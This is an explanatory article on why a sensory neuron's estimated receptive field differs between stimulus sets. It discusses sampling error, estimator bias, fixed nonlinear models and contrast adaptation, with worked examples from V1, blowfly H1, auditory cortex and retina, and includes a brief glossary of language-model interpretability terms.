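# Why a neuron's measured receptive field changes with the stimulus set: adaptation to stimulus statistics, and the comparison with language models

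## What a measured receptive field is and why it can differ between stimulus sets

The receptive field of a sensory neuron describes which parts of a stimulus make the neuron fire more and which make it fire less. A visual neuron's receptive field might be a small patch of the visual field where light raises the firing rate, surrounded by a ring where light lowers it. Physiologists usually represent the receptive field as a filter, a set of weights over space and time. They estimate it by presenting a long series of stimuli, called the stimulus set, and recording the neuron's electrical pulses, or spikes. Different stimulus sets often give different filters for the same neuron, although ideally the filter would depend only on the neuron.

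In *Stimulus ensemble and cortical layer determine V1 spatial receptive fields*, Yeh, Xing, Williams and Shapley (2009) mapped the same neurons in macaque V1, the first visual area of the cerebral cortex, with two stimulus sets. The first was sparse noise, in which small light or dark squares appear one at a time at random positions on a grey screen. The second was a rapid random sequence of Hartley gratings, which are striped patterns that cover the whole area under study and vary in orientation, stripe width and position. In layer 4C, where signals from the eye enter the cortex, the two maps agreed. In layers 2/3, which are closer to the surface and further along the processing chain, they were very different. Many cells there had several elongated subregions side by side in the Hartley map but only one, rounder subregion in the sparse-noise map. The two maps also differed in orientation,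 and the Hartley map was much closer to the orientation the cell preferred when the experimenters drifted gratings across the screen.

Receptive fields mapped with coloured stimuli also differ between stimulus sets. *Spatial Receptive Field of Color-Responsive Neurons in Macaque V1* (Yeh, 2017) mapped 206 units with both Hartley gratings and sparse noise, each made of red and green of equal luminance. The Hartley maps were longer relative to their width and had more subregions than the sparse-noise maps. Earlier groups that used dense noise had reported elongated, multi-part receptive fields in colour cells, while a group that used sparse noise had reported blobs. Given the effect of the stimulus, these groups may well have been describing the same kind of cell.

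The agreement in layer 4C serves as a control, showing that the two procedures can produce the same result. The difference in layer 2/3 must therefore depend on some property of those cells as well as on the choice of stimuli. Yeh, Xing, Williams and Shapley suspected interactions between neurons within the cortex. That is plausible, but there are several other possible explanations, and distinguishing them requires some terms.

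### The terms of a measurement

The standard artificial stimulus set is white noise. The simplest case in *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses* (Chichilnisky, 2001) is an evenly grey screen whose brightness jumps to a new random value at every time step. Each value is drawn independently from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. If each colour in each pixel varies independently in this way, the screen looks like a flickering coloured checkerboard.

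Natural stimuli include photographs, films of a walk through a wood and recorded speech. They differ from white noise most obviously in their power spectrum, which is how a set's variance is divided among spatial frequencies (coarse to fine detail) or temporal frequencies (slow to fast flicker). White noise has equal power at every frequency in its range. A photograph of a hillside consists mostly of broad light and dark areas, so neighbouring pixels are similar and most of the power is at low spatial frequencies. To imitate this in synthetic scenes for flies, Edelson, Setayeshgar and colleagues (2025), in *Context dependent adaptation in a neural computation*, start from a pattern in which amplitude is inversely proportional to spatial frequency. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so doubling the frequency quarters the power.

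Contrast is the standard deviation of stimulus intensity, usually divided by the mean. The same street has lower contrast in fog than in sunlight. In one of Chichilnisky's experiments, each colour of the display had a mean intensity of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.16, so the contrast was 0.32. Chichilnisky also uses the word for a single pixel's deviation from the mean.

To get from stimuli to firing rates one needs a model, and the usual choice is the linear-nonlinear model:

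r = f(L\*s)

Here s is the recent stimulus, written as departures from the mean, and L is the filter. The filtered stimulus, L\*s, is the sum of each part of s multiplied by its weight. The fixed curve f turns this sum into a firing rate r. Suppose a cell weights the latest frame by 1, the previous frame by 2 and the one before that by −1. If those frames depart from the mean by 0.1, 0.3 and −0.2, the filtered stimulus is 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.9. If f is zero for negative inputs and rises by 20 spikes per second for each unit above zero, the cell fires at 18 spikes per second. The slope, 20, is the gain, which is how much the response changes per unit change in the filtered stimulus. If the same three frames produced 9 spikes per second an hour later, the gain would have halved.

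Chichilnisky points out that doubling every weight in L and halving the sensitivity of f leaves the model's predictions unchanged. So if two filters for one cell differ only in height, the difference might reflect a change in gain or just how the filters were scaled, while a difference in shape is harder to attribute to scaling.

The most common estimate of L is the spike-triggered average, which is the average of the stretches of stimulus that came before each spike. Chichilnisky computed it for a macaque retinal ganglion cell (one of the cells that send the eye's output to the brain) and obtained a short film. The film was plain grey at about 200 milliseconds before the spike, and at 45 milliseconds before the spike it showed a bright patch with a faint darker ring around it.

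The spike-triggered average reveals the weights because Gaussian white noise is symmetric. Each stimulus can be treated as an arrow in a space with one axis for every pixel at every time step, and the filter L is an arrow in the same space. In Gaussian white noise, all arrows of the same length are equally likely, so any stimulus that points to one side of L has an equally likely mirror image on the other side. Both give the same value of L\*s and therefore the same firing rate. Their parts perpendicular to L cancel in the average, leaving only the part along L. With enough data, the spike-triggered average is therefore proportional to the filter, and the experimenter does not need to know f beforehand.

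The proof requires that the stimulus set have this symmetry and that f not give the same output for opposite inputs. If a cell fires as much for a dark bar as for a light one, the bars cancel and the average is blank, however strongly the cell responds.

### Four reasons for two different filters

Suppose a cell's filter measured with noise differs from its filter measured with films. The right way to predict the cell's responses to a third kind of stimulus depends on why the two filters differ.

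The simplest possible explanation is too little data. The error in a filter depends on the number of spikes relative to the number of weights. In Chichilnisky's example, the display has only 256 pixels, three colours and a window of 15 time steps, but the filter already has 11,520 weights. Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues, in *Spike-triggered neural characterization*, report a rule of thumb from V1 experiments of at least 100 spikes per dimension. At that rate the display would need 1.15 million spikes, or 16 hours of recording from a cell that fires 20 times a second. The rule comes from work that looked for several filters per cell, and a single spike-triggered average can be estimated from fewer spikes, but experimenters still have to limit the number of pixels. Stimulus sets also produce spikes at different rates. Finer pixels, for instance, tend to drive a cell less. If noise explains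 the difference, the two filters are rough estimates of the same thing. The experimenter can pool them, or record for longer, and the disagreement should shrink.

Recording more data does not reduce estimator bias. Schwartz and colleagues simulated a cell that obeyed the linear-nonlinear model exactly, with one filter and an S-shaped f. When they mapped it with sparse noise, the spike-triggered average was tilted towards one of the pixel axes, and when they used noise with a uniform distribution at each pixel, it was tilted towards a corner of the stimulus space. Neither average would converge on the true filter, even with unlimited data, because neither stimulus set has the symmetry that the proof requires.

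For example, suppose a cell responds to two pixels with true weights of 2 and 1, and its firing rate is the square of the filtered stimulus when that is positive and zero otherwise. Sparse noise lights up one pixel at a time. The first pixel produces 4 spikes and the second produces 1, so the weights in the spike-triggered average have a ratio of 4 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. If the firing rate rose linearly above zero, the ratio would be correct, and Schwartz and colleagues note that purely linear and half-rectified cells don't show the bias. If the cell had a threshold that the weaker pixel could not reach alone, that pixel would be missing from the map.

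This looks like what happened in layers 2/3. A sparse-noise map would miss weak flanking subregions that a single small square cannot drive past threshold, while a grating that covers all the subregions at once would reveal them. A cell with one filter and one unchanging curve can therefore produce two quite different maps. This doesn't show that bias explains the result of Yeh, Xing, Williams and Shapley, and the shifts in preferred orientation would need another explanation. But the agreement in layer 4C doesn't rule bias out either, since its size depends on f, which may differ between layers. For the person with two filters, bias is fairly good news, because the cell has only one filter, corrections for the bias exist, and the corrected filter should also work for new stimuli.

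A third possibility is that the cell follows a fixed rule which the model is too simple to express. In the mildest case, someone reads the gain directly from the spike-triggered average and ignores f. For Gaussian white noise, the height of this average depends on the mean slope of f over the stimuli in the set (Edelson and colleagues give the equation for this). Real cells saturate, so a high-contrast set pushes the cell onto the flat part of f more often. This lowers the mean slope, and the gain appears to have dropped although the cell has not changed.

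With a single filter and Gaussian white noise, only the height can change in this way, but with several filters the shape can change too. Schwartz and colleagues simulated a cell that takes the outputs of four filters with different orientations, sets the negative ones to zero, squares the rest and adds them up. Its spike-triggered average was roundish, with a centre and a surround but no clear orientation. The average mixes the filters in proportions that can depend on the stimulus set. For example, a cell might have a slow pathway that passes everything and a fast pathway that contributes only above a threshold. Low-contrast noise would rarely engage the fast pathway, so the measured filter would be slow. High-contrast noise would engage both, so the measured filter would look faster. An experimenter could easily mistake this for the pathways themselves speeding up when contrast rises.

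This is worse for prediction than bias is. Each filter is a reasonable summary of the cell's behaviour within its own stimulus set, but there is little reason to expect either to work outside it. Correcting the estimate will not help, because there is no single true filter to recover. Prediction across stimulus sets requires a richer model, for instance one that includes both pathways. The same parameters would then work for all the sets.

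Finally, the cell itself may have changed. Adaptation is a change in how a neuron responds to a stimulus, caused by the statistics of the stimuli it has recently received. A familiar example is the way our eyes adjust when we walk into a dark cinema. Edelson and colleagues give a more complex example from H1, a neuron in the blowfly that responds to horizontal motion across a wide field of view. They moved a pattern left and right at random velocities while varying its contrast, and computed the average velocity trajectory around a spike. The filter here is therefore a set of weights on velocity over time. They changed the range of contrasts between blocks of about 30 minutes, from a maximum of 0.15 in one block to 0.90 in another.

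They then picked out the moments when contrast stood at 0.25 and compared the filters across blocks. The filters differed, even though the velocity distribution and the contrast at those moments were the same in every block. The wider the range of contrasts in the block, the weaker the response to motion at 0.25. Because the difference follows the range so consistently, too little data is an unlikely explanation. The spike-triggered average is also a sound estimate here, because the velocities were Gaussian white noise. The effect persisted when the experimenters varied the contrast much more slowly, over times of up to 15 seconds, so that contrast in the preceding half-second would have been nearly the same in every block. This counts against the explanation that the effect came only from the last half-second, when contrast would typically have been higher in wide-range blocks.

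If the two filters differ because the cell adapted, both can be correct, each for the state the cell was in. Predicting the response to a new stimulus requires knowing what state that stimulus will put the cell in, and how quickly. A filter measured with a stimulus set that has similar statistics may be good enough, but neither filter will predict the response well just after a switch from one set to the other.

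Several of these reasons can also apply at once. Changing from sparse noise to gratings alters the number of spikes, the bias of the average, the mix of pathways the stimuli engage and quite possibly the state of the cell. Separating the effects of these reasons takes dedicated experiments, such as showing the same test stimulus after different adapting sets.

### Adaptation is relative to a time window

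Whether we describe a cell as adapting or as following a complicated fixed rule depends on how much of the past we count as part of the stimulus.

Chichilnisky's analysis assumes that each stimulus vector, the stretch of stimulus on which the response may depend, is longer than the neuron's memory, the period over which a stimulus can affect the response. In practice, researchers estimate this memory from when the spike-triggered average fades to zero, which is about 200 milliseconds for the retinal cell. This is a good measure of how long an individual flash can raise or lower the firing rate, but it would miss an effect of contrast. A bright frame and a dark frame five seconds ago both add to the contrast of the recent past, and if high contrast lowers the gain, both lower it, but they cancel in the average. So a cell may have a spike-triggered average that lasts 200 milliseconds and a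 memory, in the strict sense, that lasts many seconds.

Take an invented cell that divides its filtered stimulus by the contrast of the last ten seconds:

r(t) = f( (L\*s)(t) / c(t) ), where c(t) is the contrast from t − 10 seconds to t

The same cell can correctly be described as adapting or as unchanging, depending on how much of the past counts as the stimulus. If the stimulus is the last 200 milliseconds, the cell adapts in the ordinary sense, because when contrast goes from 0.1 to 0.3 its gain falls over ten seconds to a third of what it was. If the stimulus is the last ten seconds, the same stimulus always gives the same firing rate, so the cell never changes and the equation above is a nonlinear function with a long input.

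H1 has at least two such layers. Its velocity filter lasts about 50 milliseconds, and a description of the neuron based on a window of that length changes with the current contrast. A description based on a window long enough to include the current contrast still changes with the range of contrasts over a longer past. A window as long as a whole block would account for that change as well.

Adaptation is a useful concept even if every adapting cell is a fixed function of enough stimulus history, because that function is impractical to measure. At 75 frames per second, a ten-second window on Chichilnisky's small display has 576,000 dimensions, and recording 100 spikes for each would take over a month. Even then, a linear filter would show nothing of the contrast effect, for the reason just given. Describing the cell as having a gain that follows recent contrast expresses the long function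 with few enough numbers to estimate in an experiment.

The equivalence holds only for changes that the stimulus causes. A neuron's response also depends on its own recent spikes, which are partly random, and it may change with the animal's alertness or the condition of the preparation. No amount of stimulus history would make these effects a fixed function of the stimulus. For changes that the stimulus does cause, we can say whether the cell adapted or the model left out a fixed nonlinearity only after specifying how much stimulus history the model includes.

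The same question arises for language models, which are networks trained to predict text. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token it computes internal numbers called activations. A unit is either one neuron of the network or one direction in its activations, meaning a weighted combination of those numbers. A feature is a direction that someone has interpreted, for example as "this text is in French". A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

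## Choosing the stimulus sets and estimating a filter from each

Two filters estimated for the same neuron are easiest to interpret when their stimulus sets differ in a single statistic and the estimator works for both sets. Sparse noise and Hartley gratings differ in contrast, in the distribution of intensities and in how much of the screen each frame covers, so any of these differences could explain why their filters disagree. Using better-matched sets removes most of these possible explanations before recording, and a better estimator can remove some of the rest afterwards.

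### Varying one statistic and matching the others

The simplest statistics to vary are the mean and the contrast. *Contrast Gain Control in Auditory Cortex* uses rapid sequences of chords in which every tone has a random sound level. Three sequences have the same mean level but a narrow, medium or wide spread of levels, so only the contrast differs.

To change correlations alone, the experimenter keeps each pixel's mean and standard deviation and makes neighbouring pixels more alike. The mean is a first-order statistic, while contrast and the correlations between pairs of points are second-order. The power spectrum carries the same information as the second-order statistics. Higher-order structure is everything beyond these, including edges, corners and contours.

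An experimenter can also vary higher-order structure alone. Any image is a sum of gratings, and shifting each grating sideways by a random amount destroys the edges but preserves the power spectrum. *Contextual modulation of sensitivity to naturalistic image structure in macaque V2* pairs synthetic textures with noise made this way. On average, V1 neurons fire equally to the textures and the noise, while neurons in V2, the next visual area, fire more to the textures. The two stimulus sets would therefore give equally precise filters in V1, but in V2 the filter estimated from noise would be less precise because it would be based on fewer spikes.

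Equipment limits how well the stimulus sets can match. If the display in Chichilnisky's experiment runs from 0 to 1, its limits are about three standard deviations from the mean, so Gaussian noise just fits. Doubling the contrast would put about 12% of the values outside this range, and the display would clip them. The high-contrast set would then no longer be Gaussian, which might bias the spike-triggered average for that set only.

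Two sets can have the same contrast on the screen but different contrasts after the cell's filter. Suppose a cell passes only fine detail, and both sets have a contrast of 0.3. If fine detail makes up a quarter of the variance in white noise, the filtered stimulus has a standard deviation of 0.15. If it makes up one twenty-fifth of the variance in a set with a natural power spectrum, the standard deviation is 0.06. A cell that adapts to the contrast of its filtered input would raise its gain for the second set, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that it had adapted to correlations.

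In a two-by-two design, the experimenter shows white and correlated noise, each at contrasts of 0.12 and 0.3. White noise at 0.12 and correlated noise at 0.3 both have a filtered standard deviation of 0.06, so the cell should have the same gain for both if contrast is the whole explanation. If the gains differ, something else about the correlations matters.

### Giving the cell time to settle

Just after a switch between sets, the data come from a cell that is still adapting. If its gain approaches the new value exponentially with a time constant of 10 seconds, 5% of the change remains after 30 seconds. Dropping those 30 seconds removes half of a one-minute block but only a tenth of a five-minute block. *Neural circuits underlying auditory contrast gain control and their perceptual implications* leaves out the first 500 milliseconds of each stimulus. This removes the onset burst, but 500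 milliseconds would be far too short for a cell with as long a memory for contrast as H1.

With long blocks, the preparation can drift from one block to the next. Alternating the sets several times guards against mistaking this drift for an effect of the stimulus set. If filters from two blocks of the same set differ as much as filters from two different sets, the choice of set is probably not the cause of the difference.

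It also helps to include in every block an identical test stimulus that is too short to change the cell's adapted state. Responses to it can be compared directly across blocks, without estimating a filter, and the repeats show how much the cell's response varies from one presentation to the next.

### Two matched sets of Hermite patterns

Another way to deal with slow adaptation is to mix the two sets. Victor, Mechler and colleagues (2006) did this in cats and macaques in *Responses of V1 Neurons to Two-Dimensional Hermite Functions*. A two-dimensional Hermite function is a polynomial multiplied by a Gaussian envelope, and on a screen it looks like a soft-edged patch of light and dark regions. Their Cartesian set contains stripes and checkerboards, and their polar set contains rings and dartboards. Each set has 36 patterns, and the first three are the same in both.

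The two sets have the same contrast, spatial spread and power spectrum. Any pattern in one is also a weighted sum of patterns in the other, so either set is enough to recover a filter built from these patterns. Victor and colleagues showed each pattern and its contrast-reversed version for 250 milliseconds, then a blank screen for 250 milliseconds. They mixed both sets in one random sequence, and a full pass took 71 seconds. The cells never saw one set alone for minutes, so slow adaptation to a set cannot explain a difference between the two filters.

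The filter calculation is simple. For pattern k, the linear coefficient is half the difference between the responses to the pattern and to its reverse:

L_k = [R(pattern k) − R(reversed pattern k)] / 2

If a pattern gives 12 spikes and its reverse gives 4, the coefficient is 4. The filter is the sum of all the patterns, each multiplied by its coefficient. For a linear cell, or one that sets negative values of its filtered stimulus to zero, both sets must give the same filter, apart from noise. Each filter has 36 coefficients, compared with thousands of weights for a pixel display. The maps were estimated from a median of 4,135 spikes.

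Of the 51 units that responded to the patterns, 37 differed significantly between the sets. The shape of the filter differed in 28 units and the overall size of the response in 21. One complex cell (a V1 cell that typically responds to light and dark alike) fired about equally to a Cartesian pattern and its reverse, but for several polar patterns it responded much more strongly to one version than the other. Differences between the sets were about as common in the middle layers, which include 4C, as in the layers above and below. The agreement that Yeh, Xing, Williams and Shapley found in 4C therefore seems to depend on which two sets one compares.

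The two sets are guaranteed to give the same filter only for some curves f. If a cell sets negative values of its filtered stimulus to zero and squares the rest, each coefficient comes out squared, with its sign kept, and the shape of the sum depends on the set. But such a cell's responses, summed over a whole set, would be equal for the two sets. Squaring therefore has difficulty explaining the 21 units with a difference in overall size, and Victor and colleagues argue that their data also rule out many more-elaborate models based on it.

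In *Contextual modulation of V1 receptive fields depends on their spatial symmetry*, Sharpee and Victor (2009) asked whether the filters change consistently from cell to cell. They used a Procrustes transformation, which fits one cloud of points onto another as closely as possible, mainly by rotating it. Filter components that extended further in space changed more between the stimulus sets. The changes were systematic for odd-symmetric components, which are light on one side and dark on the other like an edge, but not for even-symmetric components, which are the same on both sides like a bar.

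One stimulus set is richer in elongated contours, and Sharpee and Victor suggest that contours alter the strength of the signals that paired light and dark regions generate within the cortex. The two sets' matched second-order correlations support this suggestion, because a correction for those correlations would be the same for both sets and could not explain the change in the measured receptive field.

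### Correcting the average for correlations

With correlated stimuli, the plain spike-triggered average spreads weight onto inputs that the cell doesn't use. Suppose two pixels each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the cell responds only to the first. Whenever the first pixel is bright enough to cause a spike, the second tends to be bright too, so the average has weights in the ratio 1 to 0.8. The correction multiplies the average by the inverse of the covariance matrix C, which lists the variance of every pixel and the covariance of every pair:

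corrected filter = C⁻¹ × (spike-triggered average)

In the example this gives the correct values, 1 and 0. The corrected average is the same as the filter from linear regression, so it minimizes the squared error between the predicted and actual spike counts. The plain average points in the direction in which the mean stimulus before a spike is furthest from the mean of the whole set. The corrected average is unbiased for any stimulus set if the cell is linear. If the cell has a curve f, the corrected average is guaranteed to be unbiased for Gaussian stimuli, correlated or not, as long as f shifts the mean stimulus before a spike away from the mean of the whole set.

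In *Estimating spatio-temporal receptive fields of auditory and visual neurons*, Theunissen, David and colleagues (2001) studied how to estimate filters from natural stimuli, which have strong correlations. Correcting for these correlations leaves more noise in the directions where the stimuli vary less. In the two-pixel example, the sum of the pixels has nine times the variance of their difference, so after the correction the sampling error is three times as large along the difference as along the sum. In natural images, power falls to a quarter with each doubling of spatial frequency, so the error doubles each time and the fine detail of the corrected filter can be mostly noise.

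Regularization reduces this noise by adding a penalty for implausible filters. The most common version, ridge regression, minimizes the squared error plus a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights. This multiplies the weight of a stimulus component with variance v by v/(v + λ). With λ = 0.1, a coarse component with a variance of 1 keeps 91% of its weight, while a component at eight times the frequency, with a variance of 1/64, keeps 14%. In white noise with a variance of 1 at every frequency, both would keep 91%.

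Regularization can make the same cell appear to prefer coarser detail in natural images than in noise. Before comparing the two filters, one can apply the natural-image shrinkage to the noise filter and see how much of the difference remains.

Another kind of constraint reduces the number of weights. *Neural circuits underlying auditory contrast gain control and their perceptual implications* requires each auditory filter to be the product of one set of weights over sound frequency and another over time. With 30 frequencies and 12 time steps, this would leave 42 weights instead of 360. The procedure first fits a separate filter at each contrast to check whether the shape changes, then fits a single filter to all the data to see how f changes. Using a single filter makes the curves comparable, but any real change in the filter's shape would then appear as a change in the curves.

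### An input that the cell ignores

Removing correlations between inputs doesn't guarantee that the average is accurate, because uncorrelated inputs can still depend on one another. For example, suppose a cell has two inputs, x1 and x2, and fires whenever x1 exceeds 1, regardless of x2. If x1 is a standard normal variable (mean 0, variance 1) and x2 = x1² − 1, their correlation is exactly zero, because x2 has the same value whether x1 is positive or negative.

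The cell fires on 16% of frames. On those frames x1 averages 1.53 and its square averages 2.53, so x2 also averages 1.53. The plain spike-triggered average therefore gives the two inputs equal weight. For the correction, the covariance matrix has zeros off the diagonal, and the variances are 1 for x1 and 2 for x2. Dividing by these gives

weights = (1.53 / 1, 1.53 / 2) ≈ (1.53, 0.76)

So an input that has no effect on the cell gets half the weight of the one that drives it. If x2 were an independent Gaussian variable, it would average zero on the frames with spikes and its weight would be zero. An experimenter who measured the cell with both sets would find a nonzero weight for x2 with one set but not the other, and might mistake this for adaptation.

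The bias arises only if the inputs are dependent and the cell has a threshold. If the firing rate rose linearly with x1 throughout, the corrected weight of x2 would be zero. For a cell whose rate is x1 when x1 is positive and zero otherwise, the corrected weights are 0.5 for x1 and 0.2 for x2. The half-rectified cells in the examples of Schwartz and colleagues showed no such bias because those stimulus sets contained every stimulus and its negative equally often, which is not true here.

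A spectrotemporal receptive field is a filter over sound frequency and time. *The Consequences of Response Nonlinearities for Interpretation of Spectrotemporal Receptive Fields* (Christianson, Sahani and Linden, 2008) used mathematics and simulations to show that, even when a sound set has no correlations, its higher-order structure can interact with a simple nonlinearity and give the estimated field weight at frequencies and times to which the neuron is insensitive. The paper also used natural sounds to show that one fixed nonlinear neuron can have different estimated receptive fields for different sound sets.

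### Looking for several filters

The spike-triggered average is no use for a cell that responds equally to opposite stimuli, such as a model complex cell in one of Schwartz and colleagues' simulations, which squares the outputs of two filters and adds them up. Spike-triggered covariance finds the filters by measuring how much the stimuli before spikes vary:

C_spike = average over spikes of (s − A)(s − A)ᵀ

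Here s is the stimulus before a spike, written as a column of numbers, A is the spike-triggered average, and ᵀ turns a column into a row. The eigenvectors of this matrix include the directions in which the variance is largest and smallest. If the whole stimulus set has a variance of 1 in every direction, any direction in which the variance before spikes is clearly above or below 1 affects the cell. For the model complex cell, the variance differed clearly from 1 in two directions, which spanned the same plane as the two true filters.

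This method is guaranteed to work only if the stimuli are Gaussian, whereas the average requires only that they be symmetric. Schwartz and colleagues tested a model cell with two suppressive filters (filters whose output lowers the firing rate) on binary noise, in which each pixel takes one of two values. The analysis returned four suppressive filters, two of them spurious.

The shape of the stimulus set caused the spurious filters. If a filter weights ten pixels equally and each pixel has a maximum value, only one stimulus gives the highest possible sum, so there is no variance among stimuli with that sum. The stimuli that best drive the cell therefore vary less, whether or not it fires. Schwartz and colleagues grouped the stimuli by their value along the spike-triggered average and rescaled each group to have the same variance in the remaining directions. This removed the spurious filters,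 though they warn that there is no general fix.

The method makes the estimated filters perpendicular to each other, though the cell's own filters may not be. Different pairs of filters in the same plane can predict exactly the same responses, so two stimulus sets could give filters that look different but describe the same cell. Comparisons between stimulus sets should therefore use the space the filters span, for instance by checking how well weighted sums of the filters from one set reproduce each filter from the other.

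### Maximizing information

Maximally informative dimensions is a method that takes account of f and does not need Gaussian stimuli. For each candidate filter v, one computes the filtered stimulus x on every frame. One then compares its distribution before spikes with its distribution over the whole set:

I(v) = Σ P(x | spike) log₂ [P(x | spike) / P(x)]

This is the average information, in bits, that each spike carries about x. The method searches for the v that maximizes it. If the cell follows the linear-nonlinear model, its firing depends on the stimulus only through the true filter, so no other filter can capture more information.

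The stimulus distribution need not be symmetric, because P(x) comes from the stimuli shown, including their correlations and higher-order structure. *Cooperative nonlinearities in auditory cortical neurons (2008)* argues this for complex sounds, although its experiment used Gaussian stimuli to allow comparison with earlier work. With enough data, the estimate is unbiased for any stimulus set that distinguishes the candidate filters, as long as the model has the right number of filters.

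The amount of data needed depends on the stimulus set. In the example above, filtering by x1 alone gives 2.66 bits per spike. Filtering by x2 alone gives 1.66, exactly one bit less, because x2 has the same value for x1 and −x1. The biased filter, with weights in the ratio 2 to 1, gives 2.64.

The maximum is in the right place but very flat. The biased filter's output is 2x1 + x1² − 1, which exceeds 2 when x1 is above 1 or below −3. A threshold at 2 therefore gives an error only when x1 is below −3, on one frame in 740, and a short recording might contain no such frame. A set in which x2 varied independently would distinguish the two filters almost at once, so the better estimator doesn't remove the need for a good stimulus set.

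In *On the Importance of Static Nonlinearity in Estimating Spatiotemporal Neural Filters With Natural Stimuli*, Sharpee, Miller and Stryker (2008) measured how ignoring f affects filter estimates. In simulations of model cells with known filters, corrected averages recovered the filters much less well from natural stimuli than from noise. They then recorded from simple cells in cat V1, which the linear-nonlinear model usually fits best. With noise, corrected averages and maximally informative dimensions gave similar filters, as the theory predicts. With natural stimuli, the two methods could give very different filters, and those from maximally informative dimensions, which takes f into account, predicted responses better.

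Regularizing the corrected averages improved their predictions but distorted their tuning for coarse or fine detail. The filters estimated from noise and from natural stimuli differed less when the estimator included f, but they still differed. The estimator therefore caused part of the apparent effect of the stimulus set, and the rest needs another explanation.

### Checking for sampling error and overfitting

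Even a sound estimator returns some filter when it is given only noise. To test for this, Schwartz and colleagues shift the spike train by a random amount relative to the stimulus and recompute the spike-triggered average, repeating this 1,000 times. Each shifted train keeps its bursts and pauses but loses its connection to the stimulus. A real filter should be larger than nearly all of the filters computed from shifted trains. For spike-triggered covariance, they test the most extreme direction first, remove it if it is significant, and repeat the test on the remaining directions.

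To estimate how precise a filter is, experimenters resample the data many times and measure the angle between each new estimate and the mean estimate. With enough data, this angular error is proportional to √(d/N), where d is the number of weights and N is the number of spikes, so halving the error takes four times as many spikes. Experimenters can therefore use a pilot recording to estimate how long the full experiment must be. Resampling doesn't reveal bias, because the estimates from every resample share the same bias.

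These errors combine when two filters are compared. If each filter has an angular error of 10 degrees and the errors are independent, the filters will typically be about 14 degrees apart even if the cell has not changed, so a gap of that size is not evidence that it has.

Flexible methods can also fit the noise in a particular recording. The usual safeguard is to fit the filter on one part of the data, choose λ on a second part and test its predictions on a third. For maximally informative dimensions, the search should stop once the information measured on held-out data begins to fall.

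A prediction score should also be compared with the highest score possible, because no model based on the stimulus can predict a cell's random variability. Sahani and Linden (2002) developed a method to estimate how much of the stimulus-related part of the response a model can capture. If 40% of the variance repeats from one presentation to the next and the model explains 20% of the total, it has explained half of what it could. In the primary auditory cortex, linear filters explain less than half of this repeatable variance even without any adaptation, according to *Input-Specific Gain Modulation by Local Sensory Context Shapes Cortical and Thalamic Responses*, so much of the shortfall may arise because the model is too simple.

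Simulation can check the whole procedure at once. In *Differences between Spectro-Temporal Receptive Fields Derived from Artificial and Natural Stimuli*, Laudanski, Edeline and Huetz (2012) measured filters in the auditory cortex with artificial sounds and animal calls that matched in frequency content, average power and modulation spectrum (how strongly the sounds fluctuate at each rate). They also simulated spikes from a linear model to see how much the two filters would differ for a cell that had not changed. The filters of many real cells differed by more than that. A simulation with each cell's measured curve f would be a stricter control, since a linear cell doesn't have the bias that a threshold produces.

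Testing on held-out data from the same stimulus set can also fail to reveal a biased filter. In the two-input example, the biased filter with its threshold at 2 classifies 99.9% of frames correctly, so it would pass almost any such test. If x2 is instead an independent Gaussian variable with the same variance, the same filter misses 27% of the spikes, and 44% of the spikes it predicts do not occur.

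## Measuring how gain adapts to contrast

Gaussian noise stays Gaussian when its standard deviation changes, so the spike-triggered average is equally valid for high-contrast and low-contrast sets. Contrast is therefore convenient for studying how a cell itself changes with the stimulus set. In 1978, Shapley and Victor used sine-wave gratings to study ganglion cells in the cat's retina, and found that the cells had a lower gain and a different time course of response at higher contrast. They measured cells that had already settled at each contrast, so their results combined immediate and slow changes.

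Smirnakis, Berry and colleagues (1997), in *Adaptation of retinal processing to image contrast and spatial scale*, found that part of the adaptation is slow. Changing the contrast while holding the mean intensity constant changed the firing rates of ganglion cells two- to five-fold over several seconds, about a hundred times more slowly than the cells' immediate response to light. We can't tell from the firing rate alone whether a cell is responding to different moments in the stimulus or to the same moments with fewer spikes.

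### The contrast-switching experiment

Baccus and Meister (2002), in *Fast and Slow Contrast Adaptation in Retinal Circuitry*, designed an experiment that separates these possibilities. They projected a uniform flickering field onto isolated salamander and rabbit retinas. Its brightness changed every 30 milliseconds to a new value drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and every 30 seconds the contrast switched between 0.05 and 0.35. They kept the mean brightness constant because the retina also adapts to the mean.

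They then fitted separate linear-nonlinear models to an early and a late period at each contrast. The early periods ran from 1 to 5 seconds after the contrast switched, and the late ones from 20 to 30 seconds after. Comparing late low contrast with early high contrast shows what changed quickly at the switch, and comparing early with late high contrast shows what changed slowly while the stimulus statistics were constant.

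A taller filter with a shallower curve makes the same predictions, so a change in gain could be assigned to either the filter or the curve. Before comparing models, Baccus and Meister therefore scale each filter so that the filtered stimulus has the same variance as the stimulus. Any change in speed then appears in the filter, and any change in gain in the curve f.

Kim and Rieke (2001), in *Temporal Contrast Adaptation in the Input and Output Signals of Salamander Retinal Ganglion Cells*, instead represent the change in gain as a difference in height between the low-contrast and high-contrast filters. They stretch the horizontal axis of the low-contrast curve until it lies on top of the high-contrast one, and multiply the low-contrast filter by the same factor, which was 1.3 in one of their cells. So one paper may report that the filter shrank at high contrast and another that the curve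 became shallower, although both describe the same change in gain.

Stretching the axis by a single factor described the change in the curve for 28 of Kim and Rieke's 32 cells. In the other four, the curve changed shape, so no single factor could describe the change. In a 2001 study of primate and salamander retinas, Chander and Chichilnisky also found that the curves of settled cells differ mainly by such a stretch.

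The curve can also shift sideways, which is easy to confuse with a change in gain. Suppose a cell is silent until its filtered stimulus reaches 0.2, and above that its rate rises by 20 spikes per second per unit. An input of 1 gives 16 spikes per second. Halving the slope reduces this to 8, and so does raising the threshold to 0.6. But an input of 0.5, which originally gave 6 spikes per second, gives 3 with the shallower slope and none with the higher threshold.

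Baccus and Meister define sensitivity as the average slope over a range of inputs, and by this definition sensitivity falls in both cases. Strictly, only the change in slope is a change in gain. Lesica and colleagues, in *Adaptation during Natural Visual Stimulation* (2007), give gain and offset separate terms in their model because the two may have different physiological causes.

### Fast and slow changes

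When the contrast rose, the ganglion cells in Baccus and Meister's experiment responded faster. Their filters reached their new shape within 0.2 seconds of the switch, which was as soon as the method could measure it. The threshold of the curve also rose, so much that inputs that had made the cells fire at low contrast now produced almost no spikes.

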